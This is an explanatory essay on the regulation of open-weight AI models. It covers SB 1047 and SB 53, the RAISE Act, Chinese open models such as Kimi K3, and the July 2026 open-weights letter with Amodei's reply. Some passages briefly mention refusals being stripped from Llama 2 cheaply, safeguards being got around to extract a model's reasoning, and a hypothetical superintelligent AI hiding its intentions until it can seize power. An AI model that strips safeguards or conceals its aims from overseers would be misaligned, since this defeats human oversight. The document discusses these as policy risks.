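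Proponents of a common standard for developers cite OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. OpenAI's test, like other tests of marginal risk, gets easier to pass as rival models improve. A fixed threshold would not have this problem, but nobody has yet agreed on one.

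Open-source groups had answered part of this proposal in 2023. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future*, a second open letter, made the familiar argument that outside scrutiny makes open systems more secure. The July paper added that outsiders who had the model itself had corrected mistaken claims about performance, which is much harder when the developer controls access. If a developer must prove a model safe before releasing it, most of those outsiders cannot help with the proof. Weights that only approved people can use for approved purposes are also not open under the Act's definition or the movement's stricter one.

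The objection about access is a good one, but a developer could meet much of it by giving the weights to independent testers before everyone else. A harder problem is that the EU may not be able to make tiered release work alone. If a developer outside the EU publishes a model that fails the European test, the Commission can fine the developer and keep companies from selling the model in Europe, but people there can still download a copy from abroad and misuse it.

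## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based in California, so a state law could regulate most of the leading American AI developers. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it had no exemption for open models. The bill sharply divided open-source advocates and safety researchers. It passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

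### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The operations threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have applied to it. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

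The bill addressed "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he was aiming at marginal risk as Stanford and Princeton researchers had described it.

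Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

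Wiener had rejected a state licence for frontier models and a right for members of the public to sue, so enforcement fell to the Attorney General. A violation that caused harm or an imminent danger carried a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. The Attorney General could also seek damages. A developer that had spent $150 million on computing would have risked a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Most of those developers would have kept their weights private, and the bill did not specify whether publishing weights could itself count as a failure to take reasonable care.

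### The clauses that open-weight developers objected to

The shutdown duty caused the most alarm. The April version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession "of a person", who was not necessarily the developer. A developer cannot switch off a copy on a stranger's machine, so if the duty extended to such copies, nobody could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. Wiener replied in May that the duty ended once a developer had released the model.

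By June the duty covered derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but the text did not attach those words to the original model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) told open-source developers they could "rest easy". Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, answered that the duty still covered every original model, whoever controlled it. The committee was probably right about the intention, because the bill classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. But the firm was right that the wording was loose, which mattered to companies that faced large fines.

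A harder problem was that the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives as well as the original model. The developer had to name tests sufficient to show that neither would pose an unreasonable risk. Derivatives included copies that strangers had fine-tuned, and Palisade Research had removed the refusals from Llama 2 for less than $200. According to Understanding AI, Meta might be able to comply only by keeping the weights private.

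Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised the same objection in a joint letter to Wiener on 8 August. They wrote that developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will write a ransom note with it. Anthropic (2024) had used a similar example in its letter of 23 July. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer cannot prevent it. But a developer can train an AI to refuse to take part in destruction, and Anthropic thought this gave developers a duty that laptop manufacturers do not have.

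Anthropic's distinction works for a closed model. But once the weights are public, anyone can train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer has little more control over its use than the laptop's manufacturer. Open-source advocates conclude that the developer should not be held responsible for what other people do with the model, while safety researchers conclude that a developer who cannot prevent a model's use in a massacre should not publish it. Understanding AI quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, as saying that if the bill stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped".

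That reply is convincing for a model that would help someone start a pandemic, but less so for one that helps both attackers and defenders. A model might contribute to a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage and also help defenders prevent several larger attacks. Understanding AI found it unclear whether a developer could cite such benefits to show that a risk was reasonable, and expected cautious lawyers to advise against release.

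Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also worried about a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which could change the computing thresholds from 2027. They feared that start-ups and universities would eventually exceed the thresholds. The $100 million minimum cost for training from scratch gave small developers considerable protection, since only the legislature could change it. But the bill at that point set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the agency could have lowered the computing threshold for fine-tuning far enough to cover quite modest projects.

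The three groups also wanted Wiener to broaden the bill's definition of an open-source model, which covered only models that anyone could freely modify and redistribute. They pointed out that many developers attach legal or technical limits to the models they publish, and suggested that he consult the Open Source Initiative. That suggestion fit poorly with their request, because the Initiative refuses to call a model open source if its licence forbids particular uses.

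### Supporters and opponents

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research organisation headed by Dan Hendrycks, who considers extinction from AI a serious danger. Encode Justice, later called Encode, campaigns on many kinds of harm from AI. Economic Security California Action wanted to hold large technology companies to account. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed labour organisations among the bill's supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, endorsed it. Elon Musk did too, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it.

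The opponents had even less in common. Meta's letter objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a duty to meet testing standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google and OpenAI, whose main models were closed, objected too. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator all had lobbyists working on the bill.

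The prominent computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng also opposed the bill. Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to spend money on lawyers, auditors and consultants to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". His education company's letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, favoured bans on specific abuses such as deepfake pornography, along with more money for safety research. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Answer.AI, a laboratory that Jeremy Howard co-founded, similarly argued for penalising harmful use. The bill also divided Wiener's own party: Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, criticised it in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

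In the joint letter, EleutherAI asked for significant changes to the bill's basic structure but did not call for the bill to be defeated. It supported the aim of responsible development and praised a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The letter came a week before Wiener announced the amendments. Only Mozilla went further. After the bill passed, Mozilla asked Newsom in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) to consider the harm to open source and "pursue alternatives".

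Anthropic moved closer to supporting SB 1047 but never quite endorsed it. In July it said that it did not support the current text but would if the legislature accepted all of its amendments. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and to face liability if a defective plan contributed to a catastrophe. It did not want officials to enforce standards before any harm had occurred, since nobody yet knew which precautions worked. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's proposal. It wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

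### The August amendments

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists most of Wiener's changes. Calvin says several were meant to protect open-source developers. The table compares the text before August with the text that passed.

| Objection | Before August | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot shut down copies they have given away | Duty covered any covered model, and derivatives the developer controlled | Duty covered only models and derivatives the developer controlled |
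| Nobody can vouch for strangers' modifications | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Officials could extend the rules to small fine-tuning projects | Computing threshold only, which an agency could change | Minimum cost of $10 million as well, which no agency could change |
| Honest misjudgements could become crimes | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
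| A new agency would have too much discretion | Frontier Model Division | Fewer powers, given to an existing agency under a nine-member board |

The shutdown amendment fully answered the objection to that clause, but the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still warned about "kill switches" when it requested a veto on 6 September. Understanding AI put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2024, so the 3 × 10^25 operations that triggered duties for fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million. The $10 million minimum would therefore have started to protect people only after officials lowered that threshold or computing became three times cheaper.

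The change to reasonable care helped less. It replaced an unfamiliar standard with the one courts already apply in negligence cases, and Calvin explains that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped the attacker. But a developer still had to consider what others might do with its weights, and could not publish them if the risk was unreasonable. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) cites a critic who thought in September that the bill could slow or stop open releases.

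The bill's final definition of a derivative, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. It would therefore have excluded a copy whose refusals someone had removed for $200, the case that worried both sides most. But a court might not have excused the developer on that ground, because the bill separately required tests for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

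Mozilla's remaining complaint was that the bill let the board oversee the thresholds without requiring that they be updated as AI proved safe. The final text did require annual updates that reflected scientific developments and focused on models posing significant risk, but it did not require officials to raise the thresholds. The open-source community would have had one of the board's nine seats.

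### The votes and the veto

The state Senate had approved an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the vote as 49 to 15, but the roll call on FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows 48 in favour. The Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 votes to 9, a much narrower margin than in May, even though the bill had become weaker.

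Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions, and that regulation should rest on better evidence of what AI could do.

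Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message. A bill that satisfied his first complaint might even have been worse for open-source developers, since it would have covered smaller models. But he was right that size is a poor guide to danger. Three months after the veto, DeepSeek released V3, the basis for its R1 model. Training V3 had taken only about a thirtieth of the operations that would have brought it under SB 1047.

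### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Wiener drew on the group's work for a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of the earlier bill, did not. The Senate passed SB 53 in May by 37 votes to none and the Assembly passed it in September by 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

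SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose their precautions. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on the tests they run on new models. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo audits, and it doesn't ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for violations, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue for damage that a careless developer helped cause.

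The law's full requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The law also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for covering too few models, but the bill he signed covered fewer companies. The revenue threshold can also miss a start-up that spends heavily on a powerful model, using investors' money, before it earns much.

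New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after lawmakers had agreed to drop this rule and bring the rest of the act close to SB 53. However, New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California usually does.

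Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, and KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) describes the company as the first large AI developer to do so. The law closely resembled what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, but without the liability for catastrophes. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had said in 2024 that they favoured effective regulation in proportion to what each developer could control. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an open-weight developer must explain its precautions but need not promise anything about copies of its model held by others. Most of the joint letter's objections therefore no longer apply, and the open-source groups could accept these laws without changing their position, but safety groups gave up the rule that might have stopped a dangerous release.

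### Federal pre-emption

Companies that disliked state AI laws also turned to Congress, which can pre-empt (override) such laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Safety groups had mostly opposed pre-emption because in the US only the states were passing the laws they wanted.

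In June 2026, a draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan divided AI safety advocates. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the bill would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their deployment. In return, developers of frontier models would have to hire federally licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Some advocates thought this trade worthwhile because Congress might take years to produce anything better. Others, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the bill, partly because it would stop states from strengthening their own laws.

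An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do whatever the auditors thought necessary. That could reopen the dispute over SB 1047, because an auditor might require a developer to keep a model's weights private. Open-source advocates who wanted one national rule instead of fifty state rules would then have to consider who licensed the auditors. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* reports that the Trump administration was also weighing restrictions on Chinese open models at the time.

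Money tied to closed developers went to both sides of this fight. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose best models are closed, donated to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. Anthropic, another closed developer, backed the rival Public First network, which supports safety laws. OpenAI said it did not direct Leading the Future, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended Brockman's donations as a way to fight back against competitors.

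### Regulatory capture and openness as cover

Critics of SB 1047 often suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. They argued that fear of catastrophe would produce a law that big closed developers could afford to follow and their open competitors could not. But OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, which they would have had reason to support if they expected it to give them this advantage. Mowshowitz made this point in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* and asked those who had predicted a permanent monopoly for OpenAI whether they would now withdraw the claim. Wiener had also refused to require licences, which would have protected established companies more than anything in the bill did.

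Anthropic influenced the bill, but most of its proposals would have made the rules lighter for every developer. It asked the legislature to remove the new agency and the perjury clause, and suggested a fine-tuning threshold of at least $10 million. This is evidence of a regulated company weakening the rules, a different kind of capture from the one the critics described.

A law can still help closed developers even if they didn't ask for it. If Meta had stopped publishing models above the threshold, people who wanted the most capable AI would have had to buy access from a company that kept its weights private. Understanding AI warned of a market with strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones. The prediction about competition was reasonable, but it does not show what motivated the people who wrote the bill.

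Supporters of the bill made the opposite accusation, that large firms were using openness as cover for opposing any regulation. Good evidence supports this in some cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended open models as a way for small businesses to compete, although most of its interests are in other areas. CalMatters also lists business groups among the opponents of SB 53, which left out the clauses that had most troubled open-source developers.

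Andreessen Horowitz also exaggerated the effect on start-ups. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill's duties applied to developers, and someone who made small changes was not a developer. The firm also warned that three models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold was for fine-tuning. The companies had trained the models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26.

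The accusation fits the non-profit groups less well, though they were not fully independent of the companies. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, it had helped to fund EleutherAI, and it belonged to the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched. But the groups' letter asked Wiener to rewrite particular clauses, and he rewrote several. Andreessen Horowitz raised objections that no amendment about open source could have answered. It argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it interfered with interstate commerce, and unnecessary because existing law already punished the worst harms.

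## Chinese open models and the open-weights letter of July 2026

The fight over SB 1047 was largely about Meta, whose Llama models were then the leading American open models. Within two years the strongest open models came from Chinese companies, which no American legislature could regulate directly. In July 2026 officials in Washington were considering whether to stop American businesses from using these Chinese models, and much of the technology industry signed a letter defending open weights. The signatories included EleutherAI, Mozilla, and also OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed.

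### DeepSeek and the American response

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with adopting this method faster than many American companies. R1's release caused a panic in American stock markets, according to CyberScoop. That April a House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek's website and app gave foreign intelligence a direct channel to Americans' private data.

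The committee also suspected DeepSeek of distilling American models by training on their outputs. Gizmodo notes that part of this case came from OpenAI, which had told the committee that DeepSeek's employees got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. A company can avoid the worry about private data by downloading R1 and running it on its own machines, since it then doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek, but the complaint about distillation applies however people use the model.

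American policy nevertheless moved towards openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described open models as strategically valuable because businesses and universities around the world might adopt them as standards. The administration wanted those standards to be American. Two weeks after the plan came out, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

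Meta partly moved the other way. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that summer that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and a year later its strongest model, Muse Spark, was closed. But AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Glimmer among the American open models, along with Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

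### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July, as it had promised. K3 ranked third among all models on one widely used index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects estimates that closed models had led open ones by six to nine months and that K3 cut the lead to perhaps three to five. K3 cost about a third as much to use as the leading American models, according to *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026). Within days of the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it did not have enough computers to serve them.

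In the same week, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. Interconnects gives a more practical explanation for the companies' own choice, saying they had to publish weights to win users, attention and feedback, especially in Silicon Valley. Their timing was good, because American closed models had just become less dependable. An export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not do this on a shared cloud service, so in June it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) released its open model GLM-5.2 a day after the order and cited the shutdown as proof that nobody could rely on American models.

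On 20 July Axios described several ways officials had considered limiting Chinese models, in a passage that Interconnects quotes. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred Americans from using their technology without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Many of these ideas dated from 2025, but Kimi K3 made restrictions seem more likely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

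The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Fable. In Interconnects' view, distillation contributed little to K3's quality. The dates lend this some support, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two and a half weeks in total before K3 appeared. But a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers in less time. Anthropic complains more broadly that Chinese companies have trained on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale.

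Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because cheap open models reduce the profits that pay for better closed ones. In the same post, which Scientific American quotes, he warned that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism". According to Weber and Renbarger, he expected no ban on Chinese models, but thought government agencies would create so much legal uncertainty that companies would avoid them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised President Trump on AI, called this use of uncertainty "completely unacceptable".

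### The letter of 24 July

Customers of the AI companies organised quickly. More than 200 start-ups and investors formed the Little Tech Alliance and wrote to the administration against a ban. Twenty-five companies and other organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), on 24 July. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Mozilla and the Linux Foundation among the first signatories, alongside Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and later had more than 270. EleutherAI was among the later signatories, but Anthropic did not sign.

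The letter does not mention China. Its signatories compare open weights to the open-source software of the 1980s. They ask the government to provide computing power for researchers and start-ups, as well as shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". Most of their case is economic, but they also make an argument about safety.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model once they publish it and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. They add that being closed does not make a model safe, because intruders can breach it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also warn that if the whole economy depends on a few closed models,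 each becomes a single point of failure. Open models, they argue, allow many researchers to examine them and develop safeguards.

The argument about defenders is strongest where closed models refuse to help them. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems after closed models refused. The argument about single points of failure is less convincing, because a popular open model can be one too, as Bostrom's worry about shared flaws suggests.

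The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This makes sense for gradual harms that a later rule can stop, such as a rise in fraud. For a model that helps someone release a virus, it means waiting for the event that the rule should prevent. The signatories favour evaluation and simulated attacks but do not propose requiring developers to do any of this before publishing.

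The letter's defense of distillation surprised Willison. The signatories call distillation a common way to improve and test models, and distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. This distinction protects small American developers, many of whom train on larger models' outputs. It does not settle how a court would classify Moonshot's alleged conduct.

### Amodei's reply

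Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that reports of a possible ban had led some people to accuse the company of wanting one, and that it had never wanted one. He argued that a ban would not reduce either of the dangers that worried him most.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights make no difference to this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. His secondary fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model will be badly aligned. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones on this second count, but that banning American businesses from using them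 would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

Amodei proposed three measures instead:

1. The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling. China makes few such chips itself, so he thinks it could not overtake American models without them.
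2. The US should deter industrial-scale distillation. He does not think distillation can put Chinese models ahead, but it can bring them within a few months of the best American ones with far fewer chips.
3. Governments should require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, and would exempt less capable models such as those from universities and start-ups.

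He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses, and that targeted laws and commercial rules should deal with distillation. But the signatories assume that wide access to powerful models will help defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even at best. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

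Tests can measure what a model helps an attacker do, but not how fast society would respond to an attack. Amodei's proposal also leaves out what happens to an open model that fails. Suppose a test finds two models, one closed and one open, equally able to help make a pathogen. The developer of the closed model can add filters, watch for suspicious requests and release it. Users can remove any safeguard the developer of the open model adds. If regulators judge each model by what its users could do with it, they may allow the closed model and block the open one, despite the same test result.

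Amodei can therefore truthfully deny wanting to ban open weights while supporting a rule that might keep the most capable ones private. He praised only open models without dangerous capabilities. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this made the statement ambiguous, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. SB 1047 had raised the same problem, and Anthropic's preference for testing over prohibition does not solve it.

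The proposal also needs China's cooperation. If only the US required tests, American open models would be delayed while people could still download Chinese ones. That would be the worst result for the letter's signatories and of little use to the safety community. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global. He thinks China might agree to at least limited cooperation against biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm China too.

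### Commercial motives

Sacks had already accused Anthropic of self-interest, writing that its people "won't stop until they kneecap open source". Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, thought the company would not sign the letter because open weights compete with its business. The Next Web added that in June, when the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had made much the same argument as the letter. The company had complained that other companies' models offered the same capability, so the order would not stop anyone determined to get it. About a hundred security specialists supported Anthropic, saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

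The comparison is fair up to a point, as The Next Web recognises. Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it could still monitor and withdraw, which is different from publishing them. The company has a commercial stake in two of its three proposals, because limits on distillation and on chips for China would weaken its cheapest competitors. But it had warned for years before Kimi K3 that releasing open weights is irreversible, and mandatory tests would also apply to its own models.

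The signatories' interests are at least as easy to find. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia profits from any model that runs on its chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that large closed developers are designing their own chips, so Nvidia may come to depend more on customers who run open models. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. DoorDash, which also signed, had deployed 25 Chinese model families.

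OpenAI fits this pattern less well, since it sells closed models and Ball had attacked open ones only days earlier. Forlini suggests that the company feared government interference with every developer, after it had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing also required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter asks the government not to restrict open weights but does not commit anyone to publish them.

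EleutherAI and Mozilla, which had defended open models long before Chinese competition was a concern, both signed the July 2026 letter. Their signatures show that the open-source movement and the industry wanted the same thing, though for partly different reasons. In 2023, Mozilla had feared that hasty rules would entrench the biggest companies. Several of those companies also signed the letter, including two that keep their best models closed.

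### Where safety researchers stood

The Center for AI Safety criticised the letter in its newsletter, *AISN #78*. It repeated the familiar warning that developers have little control over how people use open models. It also said that attackers generally have the advantage and, like Amodei, gave the example of a new pathogen. The newsletter did not ask the government to ban open weights.

The same newsletter gave as much attention to another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. They feared that AI would soon carry out AI research by itself and improve too quickly for people to supervise it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow this down. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose company had joined the letter on open weights a few days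 before. Someone can consistently support both letters, but countries and companies would have to verify that everyone, including Chinese developers of open models, was keeping to an agreed pace.

In August, Alexander argued for neutrality because he expects governments to ban open weights after a first serious incident. He thinks safety advocates should therefore use their limited influence only on dangers that would come without such a warning. A superintelligent AI that planned to seize power would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people must prepare beforehand. But everyone will notice when criminals use open models to break into computers, and he expects officials to act long before the damage becomes intolerable. He is less confident about biological attacks, though he takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of non-state attacks, in which the median number of deaths is zero.

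He also argues on tactical grounds that a campaign against open weights would fail and use up the safety community's goodwill, because supporters of open weights are numerous and convinced that they are right. He would still support a good policy that happened to make open weights harder to publish, as long as its advocates admitted that effect.

Alexander's plan has the same weakness as the NTIA's, because a ban after the first serious incident could stop only later models. He would reply that the later models are the dangerous ones, which is true if abilities grow gradually and attackers make their first attempts early. The plan fails if a single release gives many people a much more powerful weapon than they had before.

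Interconnects, whose publisher signed the July letter, takes a position surprisingly close to his. It argues that even an open release of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had at first thought too dangerous for general release, would have done relatively little harm. But it accepts that much stronger models will bring greater risks. It calls it an "incredibly safe equilibrium" for closed models to stay several months ahead, and says that an open model with abilities no closed model had yet shown would pose serious risks. It also agrees with Ball that cheap open models take profits away from the leading companies and slow their progress, which it welcomes because it gives society more time to adapt. Many safety researchers also want slower progress, but few have seen price competition as a way to achieve it.

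Others wanted rules that ignored a model's nationality. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed that any model, including a Chinese open one, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before its developer could offer it on the American market. In Britain, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised the government not to copy an American ban, which would most hurt companies that could not afford the leading American models. It preferred that Britain use the expertise of its AI Security Institute to help govern the most powerful systems.

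### The White House framework

The Trump administration's first concrete decision favoured open models. In June the president had ordered officials to create a process for testing new frontier models before release. On 4 August they described the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers could voluntarily give the government 30 days to review a model, but the framework covered only closed models that had the most advanced capabilities and were relevant to national security. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open models were exempt.

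The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A review before release matters most when the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards, but the framework applied only to developers who could. The exemption probably made little difference that summer, because the strongest American open models were well behind Kimi K3 and Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer for an American review. It would matter more if the administration succeeded in its aim of helping American companies publish leading open models.

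At the same meeting, officials told companies that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

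### The House investigation

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models in April and published their findings on 20 November. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American networks bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

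Their evidence of dependence was mixed. Airbnb said that Alibaba's Qwen models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But DoorDash could replace most of its other Chinese models more easily. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both ran the models in the United States, which the committees agreed greatly reduced the risk of sending customers' data to China.

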